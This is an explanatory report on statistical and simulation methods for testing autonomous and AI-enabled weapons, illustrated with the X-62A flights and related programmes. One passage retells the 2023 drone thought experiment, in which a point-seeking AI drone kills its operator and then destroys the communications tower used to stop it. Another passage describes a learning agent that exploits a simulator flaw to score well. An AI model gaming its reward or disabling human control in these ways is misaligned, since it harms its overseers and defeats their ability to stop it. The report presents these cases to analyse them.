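The developer may own the format of the logs, the trained model and the data used to train it. An evaluator can do little with a log without the right to use the software that reads it. Under the manual, the programme manager is responsible for ensuring that test teams have the developer's relevant datasets and trained models, and the associated data rights. Test organisations are also supposed to influence the contract so that they have access to the developer's computing environment and can check the company's own performance results. It matters when this access is negotiated, because a company can charge much more for it once the military depends on its weapon.

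Government ownership of test data does not guarantee access either. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research organisation, manages the Pentagon's raw test data under contract. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered deep staff cuts at the Pentagon test office and an end to its contractor support. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit for Congress, found that a work stoppage on a support contract then disrupted access to test data for about two months. The office's staff told the auditors that this had hampered their oversight, according to a letter published by Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026). Some needed the old data more because they were covering for departed colleagues. The auditors also found that cuts to secure workspaces made it harder to oversee tests involving classified information. GAO asked whether the Pentagon needs its own repository for digital test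 data.

There are good reasons to classify some results. If the interceptor fails in fog with heavy jamming, an enemy who learns this will wait for fog and bring jammers. But the troops who rely on the interceptor and the officials deciding whether to buy it need the same information. A public version of the results can leave out the exact conditions and still disclose that the interceptor failed some of its runs.

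On 30 July 2026, Amy Henninger, the director of the Pentagon's test office, restricted public access to 25 years of the office's unclassified annual reports, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). To log in and read them, people now need a Common Access Card, which the government issues only after an FBI background check. The Pentagon did not classify the reports, although Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* refers to the change as classification. The Pentagon said it restricted access because foreign adversaries could use AI to combine scattered unclassified details into profiles of American vulnerabilities.

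That concern is plausible for new reports, because an AI system could quickly search and compare thousands of pages. It is much weaker for reports that had been public for years, since any interested government could already have saved them. The restriction was also incomplete. According to the watchdog group POGO, the files were still on the same website on 17 August, but without links to them. POGO then published its own copies.

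Senator Warren and Representative Donald Norcross argue that the restriction goes against the intent of Congress. Their letter of 12 August cites a law that requires the director to also give Congress an unrestricted version of any annual report that is classified or controlled. Greg Williams of POGO told Bloomberg that a 2011 law requires the Pentagon to post such unclassified reports online. The lawmakers asked for answers by 26 August. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) still described the reports as restricted on 31 August.

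Officials have restricted public access to the reports before. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, they briefly took the reports off the website but still gave printed copies to news organisations. In February 2022, Senator Elizabeth Warren objected when the office released a version of its annual report labelled "controlled unclassified", meaning that it was not secret but its circulation was restricted. Congress responded that December with legislation reaffirming the importance of public access, according to Warren's office (2025). Earlier in 2026, defence officials used the same label to block the public release of GAO's annual report on the F-35 fighter. GAO's yearly assessment of major weapons programmes is the public's other main source on the subject, according to The Straits Times.

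### The 2023 drone story

Without test reports, outsiders rely more on press releases, interviews and conference talks, which can describe a result without giving any way to check it. In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. The society's published summary quoted him describing a simulated test in which an AI-controlled drone had to destroy surface-to-air missile sites. In his account, the drone earned points for destroying the sites, but a human operator had the final say on each attack. When the operator refused permission, the drone killed the operator. After it was trained to lose points for killing the operator, it destroyed the communications tower the operator used to stop it.

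News organisations around the world repeated the story in early June. The Air Force then denied that it had run any such simulation. Hamilton told the society that he had misspoken and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military. He added that the Air Force had never run the experiment and would not need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible.

He was right that the outcome was plausible. Software that learns from points can find ways to earn them that its designers did not intend, and Falco accepted 51% odds in the AlphaDogfight Trials, which shows how strongly scoring can shape tactics. But a thought experiment cannot show whether a drone would attack its operator, or how often. That would depend on whether the drone earned points for attacks without permission, whether the simulator let it fire at its own side, and whether it had enough practice to connect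 the operator's refusals with lost points. Before publishing, reporters could have asked for the points formula, the simulator version and the number of runs, which a real test would have had.

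## What a small number of runs can show

Even if every run was valid and every ruling correct, 34 successes out of 40 (85%) is only an estimate of the interceptor's true success rate, which is the share of runs it would win if testers could repeat the same mix of engagements indefinitely. An interceptor with a true rate of 80% would win at least 34 of 40 runs about 29% of the time, so the programme office cannot tell from this score whether the true rate is 85% or 80%.

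### The range around 85%

A confidence interval is the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. If evaluators calculated a 95% interval after every test they ran, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate.

The Wilson interval suits success rates from small tests. It includes every rate *p* that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, where a standard error is the typical size of the chance variation in a score. For the interceptor, the condition is:

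|0.85 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / 40)

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation whose solutions are about 71% and 93%. The programme office can therefore say that the interceptor probably stops between 71% and 93% of attacks like those in the test. If the base needs a weapon that stops 80%, the office cannot tell from the 40 runs whether the interceptor is good enough.

A simpler textbook formula calculates the standard error from the observed 85% success rate and gives an interval of 74% to 96%. This formula fails when a weapon succeeds in every run. For 40 successes out of 40, it gives an interval of 100% to 100%, as if the test had proved the weapon infallible, while the Wilson interval is 91% to 100%.

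Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many runs. With 136 successes in 160 runs, the score is still 85% and the interval is 79% to 90%. At two live runs a day, that test takes 80 days instead of the 20 needed for 40 runs.

The comparison with a human crew is less certain than either score. Suppose the crew stops 28 of 40 attacks. If the crew and the interceptor faced separate sets of attacks, the true difference could plausibly be anything from 3 points in the crew's favour to 32 in the interceptor's. If they faced the same 40 attacks, evaluators can compare them more precisely by looking only at the attacks that one stopped and the other did not. The interceptor might have stopped six attacks that got past the crew, while the crew stopped none that got past the interceptor. Between equally good defenders, a split that lopsided would occur about 3% of the time. A nine-to-three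 split would give the same totals, but a split that lopsided would occur about 15% of the time, so readers who see only the totals cannot tell how strong the evidence is.

### How many clean runs rule out a rare mistake

The interceptor never engaged the friendly aircraft. If it has a chance *p* of doing so in each run, and the runs are independent, the probability of *n* clean runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce 40 clean runs at least 5% of the time comes from:

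(1 − *p*)⁴⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/40) ≈ 0.072

An interceptor that attacks friendly aircraft in 7.2% of runs would have a clean record over 40 runs about one time in 20. If friendly aircraft came within sensor range in only 15 of those runs, an interceptor that attacked them in 18% of such runs would have a clean record just as often. Neither rate is low enough to call the interceptor safe around friendly aircraft.

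The same equation gives the number of clean runs needed to rule out a chosen rate:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≤ ln(0.05)

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

The inequality reverses in the last step because ln(1 − *p*) is negative. For a 1% rate, the result is 298.07, so the testers need 299 clean runs.

| Rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Time at two live runs a day |
| --- | --- | --- |
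| 10% | 29 | 15 days |
| 5% | 59 | 30 days |
| 1% | 299 | 150 days |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4 years |
| 1 in a million | About 3 million | 4,100 years |

If the interceptor attacked a friendly aircraft once in those 299 runs, it would take 473 runs in total to show that its rate is below 1%. A good weapon can also fail such a test by bad luck. An interceptor with a true rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the limit, would still have a 26% chance of at least one such attack in 299 runs.

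*Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, Institute for Defense Analyses, 2018) points out that militaries already field explosives whose chance of a catastrophic failure must be below one in a million or one in ten million. Analysts show this by building an argument from all the available evidence, not by running repeated trials, and the paper recommends doing the same for autonomous systems. The argument will usually be harder to make for software that learned from data. The Department of Defense notes that such components may have no underlying physical model that consistently predicts their outputs.

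Testers have no accepted number of runs for evaluating an autonomous weapon. In another IDA study, *"How Much Testing is Enough?" 25 Years Later*, Wojton, Avery and Simpson (2019) reviewed what military testers had learned about that question since a 1994 symposium. They rated progress as substantial on the use of statistics and minimal on AI and autonomous systems.

### Five wins out of five

In the AlphaDogfight Trials, Falco won all five of its fights against the pilot Banger. A system needs a true win rate of at least 0.05^(1/5), or about 55%, to have a 5% chance of winning five straight fights. The result therefore supports the claim that Falco had better than even odds against Banger under the trials' gun rule, but its true win rate could have been only 60%.

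The 55% is a one-sided limit, which bounds the rate only from below. A two-sided 95% interval leaves a 2.5% risk at each end, and its lower limit is 0.025^(1/5), or about 48%. Evaluators should choose between them before the fights, since only the two-sided interval leaves an even match plausible here.

A claim about fighter pilots in general would rest on a sample of one pilot. Five wins against five randomly chosen pilots would give the same 55%, but that figure would apply to the group from which the pilots were chosen.

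### When 40 runs are worth fewer than 40

All these calculations treat the runs as independent, but test runs often resemble one another. Suppose the testers held five runs a day for eight days. Runs on the same day share the weather, the crew and that morning's radar calibration. If the correlation between same-day results is 0.5, a standard correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3. The 40 runs then provide about as much information as 13 independent ones. The interval for the success rate widens to 59% to 96%, and the upper limit on the rate of attacks against friendly aircraft rises from 7.2% to about 20%.

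Analysts can use a mixed-effects model to estimate the variation between days separately from the variation within a day. The Institute for Defense Analyses' *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* describes software that does this and reports the resulting uncertainty. The model works better with a few runs on each of many days than with many runs on each of two days. In a full simulation, a thousand runs with identical inputs and random draws provide no more information than one run.

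Testing several copies of the interceptor does not solve the problem either, because machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same way, as Sparrow and colleagues warn.

### Conditions the test missed and opponents who learn

A success rate also depends on the mix of conditions. Suppose the testers split the 40 runs equally between clear weather and fog, with and without jamming:

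| Weather | No jamming | Heavy jamming |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clear | 10 of 10 stopped | 9 of 10 stopped |
| Fog | 9 of 10 stopped | 6 of 10 stopped |

The 85% average would apply in a war where all four combinations were equally common. But an enemy could choose to attack in fog with jammers, and in those conditions the weapon stopped only 60% of attacks in the test. Evaluators can recalculate the average for any mix of the four combinations, but not for snow, which the testers did not include.

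The usual statistical remedy is to sample at random from the conditions the weapon will meet. Sparrow and colleagues argue that this will not work for complex autonomous systems, because nobody knows how often each situation will arise, even without an enemy. The Department of Defense adds that repeating the same run gives some information about how much results vary, but little about how the weapon performs in other conditions. Repeated runs can therefore produce a narrow interval that applies only to the conditions tested.

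An opposing force that learns during the test causes a different problem, because the success rate changes from run to run. Suppose the interceptor stops the first 24 attacks, then the opposing commander discovers the fast-decoy trick and beats the interceptor in six of the last 16. The total is again 34 out of 40. If the order were random, the chance that all six failures fell in the last 16 runs would be about 1 in 480, so the commander has almost certainly found a tactic that works. An enemy who knew the trick would start with it, so the best estimate of the success rate against that enemy is 10 out of 16, or 63%, with an interval from 39% to 82%. Plotting the results in order takes a few minutes and would reveal the change.

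### What a software update does to earlier evidence

Runs flown before a software update are evidence about the old version. If the software was updated after run 20 and the new version stopped 19 of the last 20 attacks, the interval for the new version is 76% to 99%. Its record of no mistakes with friendly aircraft covers only 20 runs, so the upper limit on the rate of that mistake rises from 7.2% to 14%.

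The update may not have helped. Even if it had no effect, there would be a 9% chance that at most one of the six failures fell in the second half. Testers could check by running both versions through the same simulated attacks and examining every decision that changed. If the update altered only the colour of a warning light and no decisions change, it is reasonable to keep counting the older runs. Counting them is harder to justify if a neural network was retrained, because retraining can change the weapon's response to situations the engineers never meant to affect.

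The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists rapid configuration changes as one reason it is hard to generalise from particular tests. Ruling out even a 20% chance of attacking a friendly aircraft takes 14 runs, so a system that is updated every week and gets ten live runs a week would never have enough runs on any one version.

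A weapon that keeps learning after it is fielded changes even without an update. According to the Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems, test results for such a weapon describe it only as it was when tested, and it may forget rare but important situations as it adapts to common ones. An interceptor that meets drones every night and a friendly transport once a month could get better at handling drones and worse at handling the transport.

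Evaluators can use results from successive versions to follow a trend. The same guidebook suggests plotting wrong decisions, losses of control and other failures over time, then fitting a curve to estimate when the system will be good enough. If wrong identifications fall from 20 to 10 to 5 per 100 runs over three versions, the curve might predict 2.5 for the fourth. But the prediction depends on choosing a suitable curve, and most such models leave out changes in the environment. If the first version flew in autumn fog and the third in spring sunshine, the weather may explain part of the improvement. Evaluators also can't tell from the trend whether the next update will introduce a new fault.

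### Getting more from the same runs

Suppose testers want to know how fog, jamming and darkness each affect the interceptor. They could hold ten ordinary runs, then ten with each condition alone, and compare each set of ten with the ordinary runs. In a designed experiment, they would instead hold five runs of each of the eight possible combinations. Half of the 40 runs would then have fog, half would have jamming and half would be dark, so the testers could compare 20 runs with 20 for each condition. Changing one condition at a time would take 80 runs to match that precision, and would never test fog and jamming together.

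In the table above, the interceptor failed once in fog alone, once under jamming alone, and four times when the two were combined. This looks like a serious weakness, although at least four of six failures would fall in one of the four cells by chance about 10% of the time. The sensible next step is to hold more runs in fog with heavy jamming.

Before the test, designers can also calculate its power, the chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. DOT&E's *Value of Statistical Thinking in DOD T and E* (2016) presents this calculation as a way to decide how much testing is enough. If the interceptor truly stops 90% of attacks in clear weather and 70% in fog, 20 runs in each condition would detect the difference only about 36% of the time. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 62 runs in each. Evaluators should therefore be slow to conclude from 40 runs that fog makes no difference.

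Measuring something finer than success or failure can reduce the number of runs needed. The interceptor's testers might record how far from the base the last drone was when it fell. A drop from 2 kilometres to 300 metres would be an obvious warning, but a pass-or-fail measure would count both runs as successes. STAT COE's *Dealing with Categorical Data Part 2 of 3* (2014), guidance from an American military centre for test statistics, advises against pass-or-fail measures for this reason. If the distances follow a bell curve and 85% of runs pass, detecting a small shift takes about 2.3 times as many runs with pass-or-fail results as with measured distances.

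Earlier tests can show where runs are most needed, but test organisations have not always used this knowledge. The National Academies' *Improved Operational Testing and Evaluation* describes how the US Army planned its trial of brigades equipped with the Stryker armoured vehicle. The planners used earlier tests and simulations to calculate statistical power, but made little other use of them when dividing up the runs. They could not add runs in environments where the vehicle had already had trouble.

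### Stopping early

In a sequential test, evaluators look at the results as they arrive and stop once the evidence is strong enough. *A Review of Sequential Analysis* (Wojton, Medlin and colleagues, 2020) traces the method to a problem much like the interceptor's. During the Second World War, a US Navy captain wanted to know the chance that anti-aircraft fire would hit an approaching dive bomber, and he asked for a rule that would let testers stop early. The statistician Abraham Wald produced one in 1943, and American officials thought it useful enough to keep secret for a time.

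For the interceptor, suppose a 90% success rate is good enough, a 70% rate is not, and the service accepts a 5% risk of either wrong verdict. Wald's rule works like a running score:

1. Start at zero.
2. After each success, add ln(0.9/0.7), or 0.25.
3. After each failure, add ln(0.1/0.3), which subtracts 1.10.
4. Accept the weapon if the total reaches ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94. Reject it if the total falls to −2.94.

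The test would end if the first 12 runs all succeeded or the first three all failed. It takes roughly 20 to 25 runs on average if the true rate is 90% or 70%, while a fixed-length test with similar risks of error needs about 40. Rates in between take longer, so planners still need to allow for a maximum number of runs. The interceptor's 34 successes and six failures give a total of 1.95, so the test would still be undecided unless the total had crossed a limit earlier.

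Evaluators have to set the stopping rule before the first run. If a programme office plans up to forty runs, applies an ordinary 5% significance test after every ten, and stops at the first significant result, the risk of a false positive rises from 5% to roughly 13%.

Drug trials often use sequential methods, but Wojton and colleagues found that American weapons testers underuse them. Test plans often fix the number of runs and their conditions long in advance. Scoring a run can also take longer than the gap before the next one, especially when the programme office and the evaluator disagree about what happened. These obstacles matter for live tests scored by a panel, but much less for simulated runs scored by a computer.

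### Adding earlier and simulated runs

Bayesian methods can also reduce the number of runs needed. Evaluators start with an estimate based on earlier evidence and update it after each run. Medlin (2023), in *Improving Test Efficiency*, found that this allowed smaller reliability tests, but how much smaller depends on how relevant the earlier evidence is. Suppose the interceptor had 60 clean developmental runs before its 40 operational ones. If each developmental run counts as a full run, the upper limit on the rate of attacks against friendly aircraft falls from 7.2% to 3.0%. If each counts as half a run, the limit is 4.2%. Someone has to choose that weight, and a developer will usually want a higher one than a sceptical evaluator.

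Simulated runs are so cheap that testers can hold thousands. Miller and Duffy (2024), in *Determining the Necessary Number of Runs in Computer Simulations with Binary Outcomes*, recommend choosing the number from the margin of error that analysts want. But this margin covers only random error. If the simulated camera sees drones too clearly, every run shares the same bias. Suppose the simulator's true average is 85% when the real weapon's is 75%:

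| Simulated runs | Typical random error | Typical total error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 5.6 points | 11.5 points |
| 1,000 | 1.1 points | 10.1 points |
| 10,000 | 0.4 points | 10.0 points |

The total error is the square root of the sum of the squared bias and the squared random error, so it cannot fall below the 10-point bias. After 10,000 runs, the interval is about 84% to 86%, which is narrow but centered about 10 points from the true rate.

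According to the Department of Defense, if live runs disagree with a large batch of simulated ones, the cause is usually a faulty model or assumption, and the testers should fix it and repeat the simulations.

Live runs can also correct a simulated average. Suppose the simulated interceptor succeeds in 88% of 10,000 varied attacks. In copies of the 40 live runs, it succeeds 38 times, including in all 34 runs where the real interceptor succeeded. The simulator therefore overestimates the success rate by 10 points on those 40, and subtracting 10 points from 88% gives 78%. The margin of error is about 9 points, compared with 11 for the live runs alone. The 10,000 simulated runs reduce the margin by only 2 points because the correction is still estimated from 40 live runs. The 78% figure also depends on the simulator overestimating success by the same amount in the thousands of attacks that were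 not flown live.

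## Whether the simulation matches the real world

Before testers rely on the simulated interceptor's corrected score of 78%, they need to know how the simulator goes wrong and in which conditions.

### Verification, validation and accreditation

Verification means checking that programmers built the simulator as specified. If the specification requires drones to slow by 10% in heavy rain, verifiers check that the simulated drones do. Validation means checking that the simulator matches reality well enough for a particular use. If real drones slow by 25% in heavy rain, the simulator can pass verification and still fail validation.

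Accreditation is an official decision that a simulation is good enough for one stated use. A simulator accredited for estimating how many missiles the interceptor needs may be useless for estimating how often the interceptor attacks friendly aircraft, for example because the simulator labels every aircraft correctly as friendly or hostile.

The US Department of Defense's Manual 5000.102, *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024), sets the rules for simulations used in operational testing. The organisation that runs the operational test accredits the simulator and must state at the beginning how much uncertainty it will accept, which makes it harder to relax that limit later. For programmes under the Pentagon test office's oversight, accreditation must come before the simulated runs that count towards the evaluation, unless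 the office grants a waiver. Testers who reuse a simulator must check that it suits the new purpose.

### Validating the interceptor's simulator

Suppose the testers want the simulator to estimate the interceptor's success rate to within five percentage points. They hold live runs across the conditions that matter and record the wind, the light and the path of every drone. They then simulate each run under the same conditions, with the same version of the interceptor's software. This works best with a scripted attack, because a commander who was free to improvise would have reacted to anything the simulated interceptor did differently.

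A simulator can match the average result of live runs and still be inaccurate. Suppose the last drone falls an average of 1.5 kilometres from the base in both the live and the simulated runs. The simulated distances are all between 1.3 and 1.7 kilometres, while the live distances are about 0.5 kilometres in half the runs and about 2.5 kilometres in the other half. If drones can damage the base from within a kilometre, the simulator predicts no damage, but a drone gets close enough to cause damage in half the live runs.

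Testers can catch this by running each simulated copy 1,000 times with different random draws and checking where the live result falls among the 1,000 simulated results. If the simulator is accurate, about four of 40 live results (10%) should fall outside the middle 90% of their simulated results. If 12 do, the simulator is probably biased or its results vary too little, because with an accurate simulator, 12 or more would fall outside that range in fewer than one in 1,000 such tests.

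Finding no difference proves little when there are few live runs. Even if the real and simulated interceptors had agreed on all 40 attacks, they could still disagree on up to 7.2% of attacks in general, by the same calculation used for the 40 clean runs near friendly aircraft. That is more than the five points the testers wanted. To get below five points, they would need 59 pairs of real and simulated runs with no disagreements.

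Live and simulated runs can also agree because they share an assumption. The computer that scores shots in the live runs may use the same kill probability of 0.7 as the full simulator. The kill rates would then match even if real missiles worked only half the time. Checking that number requires firing real missiles at target drones.

If engineers tune the simulated radar until the simulator reproduces the 40 live runs, its agreement with those runs is no longer evidence that it is accurate. Manual 5000.102 therefore prohibits validating a simulation with data used to create, fit or train it. The engineers could tune it on 25 runs and keep 15 for validation, but 15 runs can reveal only large errors.

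### Conditions without live data

Under the manual, the validation plan must list the conditions testers will vary and any omitted conditions that could significantly affect the results. Where there are no live data, reports must discuss simulated results in light of that limitation, which may also prevent accreditation.

When data are missing, the manual allows testers to validate parts of the simulator separately, ask experts to review it, compare it with a more detailed model, or extrapolate from well-established physical laws. Physical laws are a good basis for predicting how the interceptor will climb in slightly thinner air, but not whether its neural network will mistake a transport for a drone in fog, because no known law describes how the network responds to an unfamiliar image.

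For the interceptor, a reasonable accreditation decision might look like this:

| Proposed use of the simulator | Decision | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing which conditions to test live | Allowed | A mistake wastes some runs but does not enter the final score |
| Estimating success against four to eight drones in clear weather | Allowed, with the error stated | Matched live runs cover these conditions |
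| Estimating success against 50 drones | Prediction only | The largest live attack had eight drones |
| Estimating attacks on friendly aircraft | Not allowed | The simulator supplies correct labels, so the software cannot misidentify anything |

### Why software that learns is harder to validate

An AI agent trained by reinforcement learning repeats whatever scores well in its simulator. If an error in the simulator makes a bad manoeuvre score well, the agent learns that manoeuvre too.

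Suppose the simulator lets the interceptor turn very tightly without losing speed, while the real one would slow down and lose its target. In attacks without the tight turn, the interceptor succeeds 70% of the time in both the simulator and reality. With the turn, it succeeds 95% of the time in the simulator but only 40% of the time in reality. A human pilot flying the interceptor by remote control rarely uses the turn, but the agent has learned to rely on it:

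| Who flies | Share of attacks with the tight turn | Simulated success | Real success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human pilot | 2% | 70.5% | 69.4% |
| Trained agent | 60% | 85% | 52% |

The simulator is wrong by about one point for the human and 33 points for the agent, so it would easily pass a validation that used only human pilots. Testers therefore need matched live runs flown by the trained agent. They also need new runs after retraining, because the retrained agent may rely on a different simulator error.

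People and software also need different things from a simulator. In *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning*, the test pilot Gregory Search (2025) notes that simulators help people see similarities with the real world, but that the cockpit layout, the feeling of motion and depth perception may be irrelevant to a machine. An agent may instead need realistic faults in its sensor data. Search's examples include warning receivers that report false threats, infrared cameras that lose aircraft against a low-contrast sky, and position estimates that can drift by 0.8 nautical miles an hour or more without satellite navigation. A pilot can practise many skills in a simulator that lacks these faults, but evaluators cannot use it to find out how an agent handles them.

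Agents can also fail without exploiting any error. *Learning Environment for the Air Domain (LEAD)* (2023), from the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, states that most agents in air combat research suit only the environment they learned in and will fail in a slightly different one. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* states that even moving an agent to a simulator for training pilots is difficult, partly because the two systems may use different formats for information and commands.

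Research simulators also leave a lot out. *BVR Sim* (2026) describes an open simulator for long-range air combat and reports that the simulator uses simplified radar and missile models and only partly models weather, electronic warfare and terrain that blocks radar. The paper presents the simulator as a tool for research on tactics, not for certification. An agent trained in it could learn tactics that would fail when terrain hid an opponent from radar.

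Testers can check whether the agent exploits errors in the simulator by running it in a second simulator built by a different team, or by changing the physics slightly. If a 5% increase in drag ruins a manoeuvre that almost always worked, they should try that manoeuvre in a real aircraft early. Engineers can also vary the physics during training so that the agent cannot rely on exact physical values, but this does not help with an effect that every version of the simulator omits.

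### The X-62A flights

The best-known public example of moving AI agents from simulation to a real fighter comes from DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, which also ran the AlphaDogfight Trials. The programme flew its agents on the X-62A, a modified F-16. DARPA had planned to try them on smaller aircraft first, but using the X-62A let the programme skip that phase and save at least a year, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023).

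*Autonomy for the World*, an account by the developer Shield AI, describes agents that trained in millions of simulated dogfights a day against increasingly capable opponents. Before flying, they had to pass further tests in simulation and on real aircraft hardware on the ground. To qualify for flight, an agent was expected to kill its opponent in more than 90% of fights it began in an attacking position, and to die in fewer than 10% of those it began on the defensive. These thresholds do not show how well the agents fought in the air.

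The flights took place in three periods:

- In December 2022, EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory each flew different agents against simulated opponents with simulated weapons.
- In April 2023, the team carried out more flight tests.
- In September 2023, the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16 for two weeks.

DefenseScoop (2024) reports 21 test flights from December 2022 to September 2023, so this total includes flights without a crewed opponent. The Aviationist (2026) counts 12 flights in December 2022 alone, although these also served a separate Air Force Research Laboratory project on combat beyond visual range. If all 12 are among the 21, at most nine flights remained for April and September. One flight can include several fights, but the published accounts do not give the number of fights.

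Defense News (2024) reports that engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of software and sometimes uploaded new versions while the X-62A was in the air. The two pilots aboard also switched between agents to compare them.

### Safety and training rules

The X-62A carried safety pilots who could disconnect the AI, and it flew under rules for stopping a fight. Shield AI mentions a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet and a minimum separation of 1,000 feet. The closest pass the Air Force has described was at 2,000 feet.

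FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports DARPA's claim that the AI did not violate the training rules, which set out pilots' safety and ethical norms. Even if the claim covers all 21 flights, an agent that broke a rule on 13% of flights would have about a 1 in 20 chance of completing 21 without a violation. The software also changed frequently, so there is even less evidence about any single version.

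### What the flights measured

Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, the programme's manager, told Defense News the purpose was to show that the team could safely test AI agents in air combat. Shield AI lists smooth control, efficient use of hard turns and accurate gun attacks among its measures. In a related part of the programme, researchers used sensors in the cockpits of L-29 training jets to measure pilots' physical responses as a clue to whether they trusted the AI.

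The wins and losses in the flights against the crewed F-16 were classified, and DARPA's announcement of the flights, *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024), contains no results. Kohler's Air Force account, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (2024), quotes Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, as saying that treating the programme as being about dogfighting "misses the point".

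Gray's view is reasonable for a programme meant to learn how to test AI safely. But without the win rates, outsiders cannot compare the agents' simulated and real performance. For example, if an agent killed its opponent in 90% of simulated attacks, outsiders could not tell whether it managed 85% or 50% in the air.

The organisations involved acknowledge a gap between simulation and flight. Hefron said the December 2022 flights revealed no major issues but "some differences" from the simulated results. Shield AI says simulation and flight "do not match one-to-one". In early flights, its agent closed in on the target too aggressively when trying for a gunshot. Pilots suggested limiting its closing speed according to its distance from the target, and engineers added this limit to its training. Shield AI reports immediate improvements in precision and safety but does not publish measurements.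 The agent may at first have been exploiting an error in the simulator, or its training may have failed to penalise a dangerous approach.

The flights also left out most of the problem of finding an opponent. Search explains that the X-62A's agent received its information directly from the other aircraft, as fewer than 100 values, instead of deriving it from sensors that can produce megabits of data per second.

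### Tests in 2025 and 2026

More recent American tests have replaced other simulated parts with real ones:

| Test | Target | Target data | Weapon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X-62A, December 2022 | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated |
| X-62A, September 2023 | Crewed F-16 | Sent by the other aircraft | Simulated |
| X-62A, April 2026 | Real T-38 jet | Real infrared sensor | None reported |
| YFQ-44A, July 2026 | Simulated | Simulated | Real |
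| YFQ-42A, November 2026 | Simulated | Simulated | Real AIM-120 missile |

The April 2026 flights addressed the weakness that Search described. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports that the agent used live infrared data to intercept an aircraft. Parallel tests covered stronger safety rules for keeping the X-62A within limits chosen by its users. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports a total of 27 intercepts in eight flights.

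The company does not say how many intercepts the agent attempted, so its success rate can't be calculated. Even if it succeeded in 27 out of 27 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be 90%. An intercept is also easier than a dogfight, because it only requires reaching a good position. Still, these flights are better evidence of how well the agent can use imperfect sensor data than any number of fights in which the opponent reports its own position.

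Lockheed Martin and the Air Force's Test Pilot School have also tested an agent that evades missiles. The project, announced in February 2026, included more than 100 test points in flight after billions of simulated missions. According to The Aviationist, the company claimed "robust sim-to-real transfer", meaning that what the agent learned in simulation worked in the air. The students who flew the tests gave feedback on software that monitors how closely agents reproduce their simulated performance in flight. The earlier X-62A accounts lack this measurement, and the company's announcement does not include the results.

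Two of the Air Force's uncrewed fighters, the YFQ-44A and YFQ-42A, have fired real weapons at simulated targets, the reverse of the usual arrangement. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) describes the YFQ-44A's July test as a complete strike against a target beyond line of sight. *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the YFQ-42A fired its missile at a "digital target" over the Mojave Desert in November. Earlier flights with an inert missile had checked the YFQ-42A's handling, its data link to the weapon and whether it carried out operators' commands precisely, according to Airforce Technology's *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*.

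These tests can show that an aircraft releases a missile safely and passes it the right information, but not whether the missile would have hit an enemy, because there was no real target. They also reveal little about autonomous decisions. The Air Force describes both aircraft as semi-autonomous, and it did not disclose the simulated combat tasks or the software used when an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A in October, according to Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*.

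More aircraft are becoming available for comparing simulation with flight. In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent had flown one of several ordinary F-16s converted for autonomy tests. Testers could use these aircraft to conduct more matched runs than the X-62A alone allows, but outsiders would learn the size of the gap between simulation and flight only if testers published the comparison.

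### How far simulation can replace live tests

Search makes a strong practical case for relying more on simulation. The X-62A flights required months of planning, dozens of organisations and millions of dollars of flight time, which he argues is too slow and expensive for an air force that wants more than 1,000 uncrewed fighters. Lockheed Martin says its engineers can test updates within hours and send them to the X-62A confident that they will work as expected. Simulation also lets testers try situations too dangerous to stage, such as an interceptor losing control above a crowded airfield.

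Hefron drew a different lesson from the December 2022 flights. He said the differences from simulation showed the importance of flight testing advanced autonomy, and of using aircraft with software that engineers can change quickly. Shield AI's experience supports him, because the agent passed the simulated tests before pilots noticed its dangerous approach in flight.

The Pentagon's Manual 5000.102 allows simulation results to replace some of the live data that a test would otherwise require. According to the manual, this may be necessary when, for example, real enemy weapons are unavailable, a scenario is too large or dangerous to stage, or there are too few friendly forces. But it also calls for live data to validate the simulation. Manual 5000.101, the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), describes simulation of AI-enabled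 and autonomous systems as a complement to live data. It calls for using simulation to explore rare and dangerous conditions. Neither manual sets the share of runs that testers may simulate.

Manual 5000.101 excludes agents trained by reinforcement learning, but Manual 5000.102 still governs their simulators. Manual 5000.102 has no specific procedure for testing an agent in the simulator where it was trained. A programme could follow that manual's general rules and still miss the tight-turn problem if its live data came from human pilots.

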